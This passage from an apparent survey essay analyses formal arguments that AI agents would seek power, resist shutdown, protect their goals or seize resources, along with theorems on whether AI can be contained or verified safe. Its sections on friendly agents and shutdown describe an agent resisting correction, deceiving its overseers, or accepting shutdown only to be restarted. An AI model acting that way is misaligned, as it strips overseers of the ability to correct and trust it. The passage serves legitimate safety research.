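Bostrom argues that because these things would help most agents, many agents will pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might well fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by stopping to gather resources or improve its own mind.

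Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could get resources at much lower cost than we can. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says its costs are low is making an assumption about its desires. This seems only partly right, because an agent that can earn a fortune in a second gives up less of almost anything else it might want than a person who needs thirty years to do it.

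David Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that predictions of catastrophe need the still stronger claim that agents would pursue these aims far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So predicting that an agent will seize power requires knowing how much it cares about what it would damage by doing so.

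### Stopping or continuing

An observer might be able to forecast an agent's choice without knowing its goal. For example, an agent can stop, which leads to end state A, or continue, which lets it choose later between B and C. The observer knows nothing about the agent's utilities, so they treat the utilities of A, B and C as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best, so continuing is best with probability 2/3.

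*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gets the same figure by counting. In its simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, the player can die at once, or survive and eat either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them, so a utility-maximising player would survive in the other four.

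The figure changes if the observer has reason to think that the agent favours A. Suppose that all three utilities are uniform draws between 0 and 1, but training has added a bonus *d* to the utility of A. If continuing leads to a choice among *n* end states, stopping is best with probability

*d* + (1 − *d*ⁿ⁺¹)/(*n* + 1).

The table gives the probability that continuing is best.

| Bonus for A | Two end states after continuing | Ten end states after continuing |
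|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 41% |

With two end states, a bonus of about 0.17 makes stopping as likely as continuing. Adding end states raises the probability of continuing, but never above 1 − *d*. With a bonus of 0.5, at least half of all such agents will stop, however many options they give up. The figures in the table also apply if A has no bonus and continuing carries a penalty of *d*, so a modest penalty can keep an agent from pursuing an outcome it would otherwise choose.

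The forecast also depends on how the observer lists the end states. If B and C differ only in ways the agent doesn't care about, it gives them the same utility and continues with probability 1/2. If the observer splits C into two end states and draws a separate utility for each, the probability rises to 3/4, although nothing about the agent has changed. The original 2/3 comes from the observer's decision to treat A, B and C as three distinct outcomes, each equally likely to be the agent's favourite. This may be reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the agent, but people usually know something about how an AI was trained.

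### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove much more general results of this kind. They assume a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and an agent that always knows which state it is in and follows the best policy. They define the agent's power in a state *s* as

((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)].

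Here R(*s*) is the reward for *s*, V(*s*) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward. If rewards are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down for good has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

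Suppose an agent can go left into one room or right into another, which offers everything the left room does and more, and that it cannot reach either room any other way. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards in the left room with those of the matching states in the right room makes right the better choice. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so of the reward functions that favour one direction over the other, at least half favour right. In the same sense, a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, because doing so would reduce its options.

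Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time does best not to settle permanently in any particular state when others are available. This applies both to shutdown and to the middle of a room. A robot may pass through the middle of a room on its way somewhere else, but it can't leave shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether.

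"Most" here means most of the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the states, with each way counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some of these assignments may be more likely than others in practice. The theorems also don't cover utility functions over whole histories, environments the agent can only partly observe, or rooms that match only approximately. High power doesn't always predict behaviour either. A state can have high power because an agent would do extremely well there under a few reward functions, even though going there would be a detour under most.

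Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent follows the best policy. They require only that its choices be retargetable, meaning that changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to the smaller set has *n* distinct rearrangements that lead to the larger one, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set. In the example of stopping or continuing, *n* is 2. An agent that picks an end state at random also continues with probability 2/3, and so does an anti-rational agent that always picks the worst. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that always stops, regardless of its utilities, because that agent isn't retargetable.

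The forecast also holds for an agent that picks at random, which makes it more robust, because an observer doesn't need to know that the agent is rational. But a random agent gains nothing from having more options, so the forecast comes from the number of outcomes on each side.

Greater ability can make an agent more retargetable. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, a learning method from 2015, never discovers how to leave the first room, so rewarding it for items elsewhere cannot make it leave. Such rewards probably can redirect Go-Explore, a later method that explores much better. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and that most reward settings will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world.

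### Burning bits for energy

Benson-Tilsen and Soares study resources more directly, using the model of separate regions that also applied to the delivery agent. An agent's resources determine which actions it can take, and it chooses the plan with the highest final utility. Their strongest theorem gives conditions under which every optimal plan takes resources from a region. The agent must be able to recover whatever it spends there, and the resources it gains must allow a better plan for the other regions than any it could carry out without outside resources. The resulting gain in utility must also exceed the largest difference in utility that events in the region itself could make.

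Suppose the agent can get a utility of 100 outside a valley without the valley's resources, and 110 with them. If the best and worst possible states of the valley differ by 5 in the agent's utility, it will take the resources, because it gains 10 elsewhere and can lose at most 5 in the valley. If the resources would raise its utility elsewhere only to 103, the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent will take them.

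Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which every region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, and gives more weight to some regions than to others. If it is indifferent to one region, and the others start with enough 0s, it burns every bit in that region except perhaps one. If it left more, it could burn another bit and use the energy to create a 1 in a region it cares about. If it does care about the region, it still burns or flips every 0 there except perhaps one.

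If people live in one of these regions, the agent won't leave them alone in either case. This is a reply to critics who expect a powerful AI to ignore humanity because resources are plentiful elsewhere. Abundant energy in the asteroid belt doesn't make the Earth's energy worthless, and each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Other critics expect AI systems to become ethical because they gain from trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that an agent will trade with people, but only while it gains more by trading than by taking what it wants.

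The model in effect assumes that the agent knows all the consequences of its actions, so it can't show when an uncertain agent would judge that taking resources is too risky. The agent also stands outside the world it acts on, so the model can represent its survival only crudely. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems show what an agent would do if it found a way to take resources, but not whether a real system with limited computing power would find one. The conclusion about people also depends on the agent caring too little about them, and whether it does is what an observer most needs to know.

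### Desires drawn at random

Gallow asks what an observer should expect of a perfectly rational agent whose desires are drawn at random. He assigns a random utility to each possible world, which is a complete way things could be, including which act the agent chooses. The utilities all have symmetrical distributions with the same mean, and the utility of one world gives no information about the utility of another.

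In a single choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With more acts, it is somewhat biased towards those that leave less to chance, at least if the utilities follow the same normal distribution. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over several worlds, so very good and very bad worlds tend to cancel out. An act with a certain result involves no averaging, so it is more often the best option and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent chooses the three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, so the bias is small.

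He also finds a bias towards keeping more choices for later. Suppose there are five prizes, and the agent can take today's or wait for another tomorrow. If each prize is equally likely to be the one it wants most, it waits on the first day with probability 4/5. The third bias is towards keeping its desires. Suppose the agent will later choose *a* if it changes its desires, but can choose between *a* and *b* if it keeps them. Since it may also care whether its desires change, there are three different outcomes, and two of them require keeping its desires. If the outcomes' utilities are identically distributed, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3, as in the case of stopping or continuing.

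Gallow's argument supports only this last goal on Bostrom's list. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. An agent that enhances its own mind may even leave more to chance, since it can't tell what it will decide afterwards.

A bias towards more choices need not favour survival either. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires that picks a plan and sticks to it is much more likely to play.

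Gallow also proves that in a single choice among *n* acts, each act has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's desires therefore can't rule out any act. Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's later claim, in *Superintelligence* (2014), that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating superintelligent AI, though he doesn't conclude that such AI is safe.

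His assumptions may hide some of the convergence Bostrom had in mind. If the utility of one world gives no information about the utility of any other, an agent that highly values a world with a million paperclips is no more likely than any other agent to highly value one with a million and one. But real goals usually concern features that many worlds share, such as the number of paperclips, and resources are useful because an agent can use them to produce more of such a feature.

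### Ruling out the worst or aiming for the best

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique without assuming this independence. He assumes only that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function, that no utility function is excluded in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes).

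Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely to choose one option over another if it offers every lottery the other does and some more. If it extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept a sufficiently small risk of a bad outcome to get it. He thinks this partly vindicates the claim that survival is a convergent goal. A surviving agent could do nothing, and if that has the same results as its destruction, survival offers every lottery that destruction does and more. The same is true of free information, since the agent can always ignore what it learns. He considers the case for resources weaker, because few resources help with every end.

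Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A "veto" lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An easy-to-please agent, which assigns utility 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth, prefers the veto because it gives an expected utility of 1, compared with 5/6 for the boost. A hard-to-please agent, which assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest, prefers the boost because it gives an expected utility of 1/2, compared with 1/3 for the veto.

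An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common can't predict the choice. Tarsney uses this example to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. To predict their choices, a ranking has to leave some options uncompared or use information about where the agents' goals come from.

The forecast that an agent will seek power is more reliable if the agent could get nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power helps with almost any goal, so the agent will be tempted to seek it unless it already expects a very good outcome or would have to sacrifice a great deal. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up a quiet life, instrumental convergence may be of little use for prediction. An observer therefore also needs to forecast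 how much power the agent could get.

### Counting sheep in Dreamland

Thorstad accepts that agents have reason to put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals, but he denies that the theorems of Turner and colleagues support predictions of catastrophe. One objection is that the theorems support the claim that an agent would resist shutdown, which may explain why people couldn't stop it from disempowering them but doesn't show that it would try to. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense.

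Thorstad also tests the counting method on an invented case in which developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move between but never leave. In each of these states, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything outside it, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. If so, developers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland.

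Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the obvious reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between one kind of sheep-counting and another, but notes that giving this reply means abandoning the method that made shutdown look unattractive, which was counting end states without asking whether the agent cares about the differences between them. Dreamland doesn't show that agents will accept shutdown. An agent that wants paperclips would avoid both Dreamland and shutdown because it makes no paperclips in either, but we need to know something about its goal to predict this.

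His most general objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder as options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

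Turner and Tadepalli's work suggests that at least some of the rearrangements correspond to agents that developers could have built, because a different reward function might have trained different goals into the same system. But developers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may still be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is therefore largely about how reliably training produces the values that developers intend.

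Thorstad is fairly optimistic about misgeneralised goals. He thinks the best-known examples involve very simple systems, while language models understand moral instructions. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is evidence that the model could identify what people would want, but weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do with real power.

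Tarsney takes no position on whether the goals of future AI agents will be anything like random, or on how hard it will be to give them good ones. But he points out that a forecast doesn't have to be confident to matter, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

### Friendly agents need means too

A forecast that applies to agents with almost any goal also applies to many friendly ones. Turner and Tadepalli note that we would want a robot mapmaker to avoid being deactivated. Thorstad notes that an agent might seek power, in the sense Turner and colleagues define, in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. If friendly and unfriendly agents are equally likely to protect themselves, an observer who sees an agent do so learns nothing about which kind it is.

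Several of these means also conflict with human control. People who discover a mistake in an agent's goal will want to correct it, but the correction would make things worse by the standard of the agent's present goal. The agent therefore has a reason to resist, and possibly to deceive them. People also can't use the resources it takes. Gaining power doesn't always reduce someone else's, though. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would happily accept any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza and nobody loses any. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it.

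Because of convergence, an agent's acceptance of shutdown might still be evidence that it is friendly. Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be friendly or to have random goals. The observer also expects friendly agents to accept shutdown 95% of the time and agents with random goals to accept it one third of the time, as in the case of stopping or continuing. If the agent accepts, the probability that it is friendly rises from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.33), or about 74%. But if unfriendly agents expect people to restart agents that cooperate, they may accept just as often as friendly ones, in which case the probability stays at 50%.

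A refusal to shut down can be just as hard to interpret. A surgical robot that won't switch off halfway through an operation may be protecting its patient or itself.

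## Can friendly behaviour be proved in advance?

If observers could prove from an agent's code, before running it, that its behaviour will stay within acceptable bounds, they would not have to interpret its refusal to shut down. Programmers already prove some properties of software this way. The best-known argument that nobody can prove such bounds for a very capable AI comes from the theory of computation, which Alan Turing and Alonzo Church founded in the 1930s.

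### Programs that never stop

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that can take any program and any input and correctly determine, in finite time, whether the program will halt. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that is still going after a year may stop the next day. Even very short programs can be hard to judge. For example, a few lines of code can search for whole numbers that violate Fermat's last theorem and stop if any are found. Proving that this program never halts means proving the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

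Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Suppose there were one, called H. We could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would halt when given its own code as input. Contrary runs forever if H answers "halts", and stops if H answers "runs forever". If we give Contrary its own code, either answer from H is wrong, so H can't exist.

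In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost any question about a program's behaviour. By Rice's theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can sort every program correctly into the two groups. For example, no procedure can check, for every program, whether it correctly identifies prime numbers. The theorem doesn't apply to facts about a program's text, so a procedure can check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines.

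*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. Suppose a test always correctly determined whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any program T and input I, we could write a program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation, so that T itself can't hurt anyone, and then runs a routine that harms people if T finishes. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I. Applying the test to HaltHarm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the test can't exist.

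To extend this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, take input as complex as the state of the world, and perform at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that total containment is impossible, meaning that no method can both stop such a machine whenever it would do harm and let it run whenever it wouldn't.

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, proves a similar result for agents that act and observe in turn. A behavioural standard sorts every possible history of actions and observations into Good and Bad. Jilk requires only that at least one history is Bad, and that an agent with a Good history so far can always keep it Good. It then follows from Rice's theorem that no procedure can decide, for every agent, whether it always meets the standard. (The proof also needs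 at least one program to meet the standard, which Jilk's conditions don't quite guarantee. If none did, a test could correctly answer "no" every time.)

### Calculators and other particular programs

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2021), Jaime Sevilla and John Burden reply that these theorems are about tests that work for every program, while engineers only need to know about the program they are building. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that people build reliable calculators even though no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will always behave like one.

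A test can also reject every program that it fails to prove safe within a set time, such as an hour. It will reject some safe programs, but it will never approve a harmful one, provided that its definition of harm is right. The developers of a rejected program can rewrite it so that its safety is easier to prove. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate tests are possible, with an error rate that may be tiny but is never zero. They don't mention that all the errors could be rejections of safe programs.

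They doubt that formal verification, the practice of proving that software meets a specification, would work on a superintelligent machine. It works for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but they expect a superintelligent machine to use an unrestricted programming language and take the state of the world as input. Sevilla and Burden answer that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident. They think a highly intelligent system could probably simulate any program, and note that language models with external memory already can. They place the burden of proof on those who call a system safe.

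An agent's ability to run any program is less of an obstacle to proving it safe than "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" suggests. A web browser runs code written by strangers, and its developers prevent all of that code from reading the user's files without predicting what each piece will do. The paper's example program, HaltHarm, is unpredictable only because it runs a harmful routine when another program, T, finishes. If nothing T does can trigger that routine, it no longer matters whether T halts. This is harder to arrange for an agent in the physical world, where the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on the circumstances. Stopping a delivery van is harmless in most streets but may block an ambulance outside a hospital.

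The theorems also depend on programs having unlimited time. Suppose an agent takes exactly 100 actions, spends at most a second choosing each, and receives one of ten possible observations after each. A procedure could in principle check what the agent does for every possible sequence of observations. There are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, too many to check one by one, but a proof might cover many of them at once.

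### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that no simple procedure can predict whether an intelligent agent will stay within a target set of outcomes would rule out even a safety test designed for one particular agent. It runs as follows:

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a safety test exists for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent can use it to predict with certainty the results of any deliberation that affects its chance of causing outcomes outside the target set.
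3. Therefore no such test exists.

The argument for the first premise is that deliberation consists in weighing reasons, and that an agent can't know the result without weighing them. The second premise is supported by three further claims: the test would predict the relevant deliberations, a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any computation sufficiently simpler than itself, and the test has to be simpler than the agent.

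A safety test can rule out harmful decisions without predicting which decision an agent will make. The delivery agent's software, for example, discards every plan that stops a van outside the hospital, then compares the rest. The agent can know this about itself without knowing which route it will choose. It can therefore be certain that it won't decide to stop a van there, which is all a safety forecast needs. To rule out such forecasts, the first premise would have to be that an agent can never exclude even one result of its deliberation, which is much less plausible. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could reply that discarding plans limits the agent's deliberation and isn't part of it. But a forecast based on such limits would still show that the agent is safe in that respect.

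The test also doesn't have to be simpler than the agent. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a more complex test might itself be a general intelligence, which would need another test, and so on. They consider a test that is complex but stupid, and object that nobody has shown that one exists. Proof-checking programs come close, however. To check a proof with a billion steps, such a program applies a few fixed rules to each step. This may take far more computation than one of the agent's decisions, but the checker has no goals and doesn't deliberate. It can also run for a month before deployment, whereas the agent may have only a second to decide, so the agent couldn't use the checker to shorten its own deliberation.

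Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their argument doesn't exclude probabilistic forecasts. But because the stakes are so high, they want any such forecast to have a provable margin of error, and they know of no method that provides one for the systems likely to become generally intelligent. They also cite the good regulator theorem of 1970, which they take to mean that a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls. A controller for an advanced AI would then be about as complex as the AI, and people might need to predict the controller too. This requirement seems too strong, since a fuse protects a house from dangerous currents without having the structure of the appliances in it.

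### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A proof about an agent's present code may not cover new code it writes for itself or a successor it builds. Jilk points out that if a standard of behaviour also applies to an agent's successors, no procedure can decide in general which histories are Good, because it would have to judge arbitrary programs. Researchers at MIRI therefore tried to design an agent that would approve a successor only after proving that the successor keeps the original agent's goals.

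Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, compare two military systems. Existing methods could establish that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement. This would be harder to establish for an artificial general that runs an entire war, because it has to invent strategies that its designers didn't foresee. By Vinge's principle, an agent building something smarter than itself faces the same problem and has to reason about its successor's general properties. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on this problem, the usual framework of expected utility maximisation doesn't capture such reasoning. The paper reviews work on agents that use formal proofs instead. Fallenstein and Soares considered these agents the best available model, but thought real agents unlikely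 to base all their behaviour on proofs.

The obvious plan is to give the successor the same standard of proof as the original agent. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described why this fails:

1. Agent A takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe.
2. A considers building B, which is faster but follows the same rule. From B's code, A can prove "if B does X, then T contains a proof that X is safe".
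3. To approve B, A has to prove "if B does X, then X is safe".
4. To get from one to the other, A needs "if T contains a proof that X is safe, then X is safe".
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that last statement only if it can already prove that X is safe.

A can therefore vouch for the actions it has checked itself, but not for the ones it leaves to B, even though A builds B to choose those actions. If T could prove the statement in step 4 for every action, it could also prove that every action is safe, including blowing up a hospital. A can't vouch for an exact copy of itself either, so the problem doesn't come from B being more intelligent.

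The theorem seems less strange when applied to a false statement such as 0 = 1. Suppose T could prove "if T contains a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T can also prove that 0 = 1 is false, it could prove that it contains no proof of 0 = 1, and therefore that it is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem prevents a formal system from certifying all its own proofs at once. It doesn't prevent people from using that system to prove that a particular program never issues a certain command, or from using a stronger system to certify the weaker one's proofs. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* therefore goes too far in concluding from the theorem that people can never fully verify an AI's safety.

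### Partial solutions

One partial solution uses a series of formal systems. Suppose A reasons in a system T₃, which includes the assumption that whatever T₂ proves is true. A can then trust a successor that reasons in T₂, and that successor can trust one that reasons in T₁. But each successor has a weaker system than the agent that built it, and after a fixed number of generations no weaker system is left.

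Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a version of this idea in HOL4, a program for constructing and checking proofs. They added the assumption that a large cardinal exists, an infinite number so big that ordinary set theory can't prove there is one. This let them describe a model of HOL4's logic inside that logic, and so infer a statement from "this statement is provable".

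An agent that trusts its successors too readily can fail in a different way. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call this the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. On Monday, it reasons that on Tuesday it will either press the button or have a proof that it will press it later. It trusts its future proofs, so it concludes it can safely wait. It reasons the same way every day, so it never presses the button.

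*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that no such machinery is needed, because any agent that acts on proofs must already believe, outside its formal system, that those proofs are reliable, and it can extend this belief to other agents' proofs. This is a fair description of mathematicians, who use one another's theorems without first proving that mathematics is consistent. But an agent that acts only on what it can prove can't use this belief unless its designers add a rule for doing so. The designers would then be vouching for the formal system themselves, and they would still have to make sure that the rule doesn't lead to procrastination.

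Another approach replaces proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, though Soares and Fallenstein noted that many of the same obstacles reappear in early probabilistic logics. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for expected-utility maximisers that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses the act it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

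One version of this agent chooses a complete policy at the start. For every policy that involves modifying itself, there is another that behaves the same outwardly without doing so. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But utility can also depend on the agent's code if others read it and treat the agent differently as a result, as Alice did when the AGI added a penalty for breaking promises.

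Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has settled all its future acts in advance never has to trust a later version of itself. They also study a version that chooses each act separately, which may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a green and a red button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability *p* to choosing green the other time, green is worth 10*p* dollars in expectation and red is worth 5(1 − *p*), so it chooses red whenever *p* is below one third. Such an agent has a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues can prove that the agent won't want to modify itself if these coordination problems never arise, but they call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for weaker ones.

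Even a complete solution would only ensure that an agent's successors keep its goals. If the original agent wanted only paperclips, its successors would too.

### What the proof would have to cover

To prove that an agent will be friendly, one would have to show that its code pursues the stated utility function, that this function captures what people accept, and that the world model behind the proof is accurate. In an example from Jilk, developers add a component to an agent that reports whether the agent will choose a Good or a Bad action. They program it to report "Good" every time, and easily prove that it always does. This proof of good intentions is valid but worthless, because the rest of the agent's software determines what it does.

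Opacity mainly prevents developers from proving that a learned system's code pursues the stated utility function. Unlike Deep Blue's code, a neural network's code mostly does arithmetic on learned numbers, and no line of it specifies the system's goal. Jilk adds that if a system keeps learning, the proof must cover everything the system might experience, and developers must produce a new proof each time they revise the code.

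Jilk suggests putting a separate program between the agent and the world to check each proposed action against the standard and replace any that fails. Developers could prove this "deontological governor" correct once, and it would work however opaque the agent was and whatever it learned. The standard would also have to forbid the agent from tampering with the governor.

Making an agent transparent does not ensure that its utility function, or the governor's standard, captures what people accept. A fully transparent delivery agent that valued only parcels would still block the ambulance. Jilk considers the rule "never kill a human". If the rule lists forbidden weapons and poisons, the list will never be complete, and an agent that gains by killing will find a method that isn't on it. If the rule instead forbids causing a human's death, somebody has to define "cause", including how much risk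 to a person is acceptable.

If the proof relies on the agent's own world model, opacity is again an obstacle. Bellot and colleagues showed that even unlimited data on an agent's behaviour may not reveal what it believes about a new setting. If engineers instead write their own model to check the agent's actions, they can read it, but it may be wrong. Jilk argues that our best physics is incomplete, that even the motion of three bodies under gravity is hard to predict far ahead, and that models of human psychology are much worse. He concludes that nobody can prove that a general AI's actions will have good outcomes, and that researchers should stop using words such as "guarantee" and "ensure".

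### Guaranteed safe AI

Several well-known AI researchers have nevertheless proposed building AI with safety guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. In principle, the AI can remain opaque if the verifier can check its proposed plans without anyone knowing why it proposed them.

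Such a guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of serious harm is at most 0.1% if the model is accurate, and there is a 2% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The upper bound on the overall probability of serious harm is then 0.98 × 0.1% + 2%, or about 2.1%, and a better proof cannot bring it below 2%.

Jilk's objection to proofs about outcomes, made eight years earlier, applies to this proposal. It is strongest for a general assistant that deals with people, because a model of the assistant's effects would have to include how those people respond. Jilk accepts that formal methods can be useful in narrow domains. Engineers can describe how trains move on a track much more completely than they can describe the effects of a conversation, so a guarantee about a train scheduler could be worth having even if it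 falls short of certainty.

Proofs are becoming easier to produce. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* argues that progress in verification and language models is a reason to reconsider programs that inspect and modify themselves. Such programs have been hard to reason about because the meaning of their code can change while they run. Amin proposes that every modification should come with a proof, which would allow properties of the whole system to be proved despite the changes. If the program that checks these proofs stays fixed, the proofs can be checked without trusting the AI that wrote them, and checking each modification separately can avoid the Löbian obstacle. Easier proofs also answer part of Jilk's objection to having to start again after every revision.

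Proving that an agent will be friendly requires deciding what to prove. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) argues that faster problem-solving on tasks with checkable answers doesn't explain why capable models remain difficult to deploy in open institutions. It proposes "intent compilation", which means turning a partly specified purpose into documents or code that others can inspect and that constrain the agent. A proof can establish that an agent obeys such constraints, but people still have to judge whether the constraints express what they meant.

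Proofs that are quick to produce can make that judgement easier by showing people what a specification allows. Suppose a delivery company asks a verifier to prove that forbidding vans to stop outside the hospital will always let an ambulance through. The verifier finds a counterexample in which the vans keep moving but are jammed so closely together that they block the ambulance, and an engineer corrects the specification before any van sets out. If each proof took a specialist several weeks, the company might check only a few such questions, but with an automatic prover it could check thousands. Somebody still has to think of asking about ambulances, and the traffic model has to include them. An AI could suggest further questions, but if its goals are opaque, the engineer can't be sure it has included the ones that matter.

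## Do measured preferences and internal inspection predict what present AI models do?

Engineers could better judge whether to trust an AI's suggestions if they could measure its goals. Researchers have tried to measure the goals of large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots and most AI agents. Nobody writes a utility function into these models, but one might still fit their choices and help predict their other behaviour.

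### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which the model would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They took the share of answers favouring an outcome as the probability that the model prefers it to the other.

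They then fitted a utility function to these probabilities. Each outcome's utility is a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick *x* with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. A program adjusts the means and variances until the formula matches the recorded answers as closely as possible. Mazeika and colleagues then checked how well the fitted utilities predicted the models' preferences.

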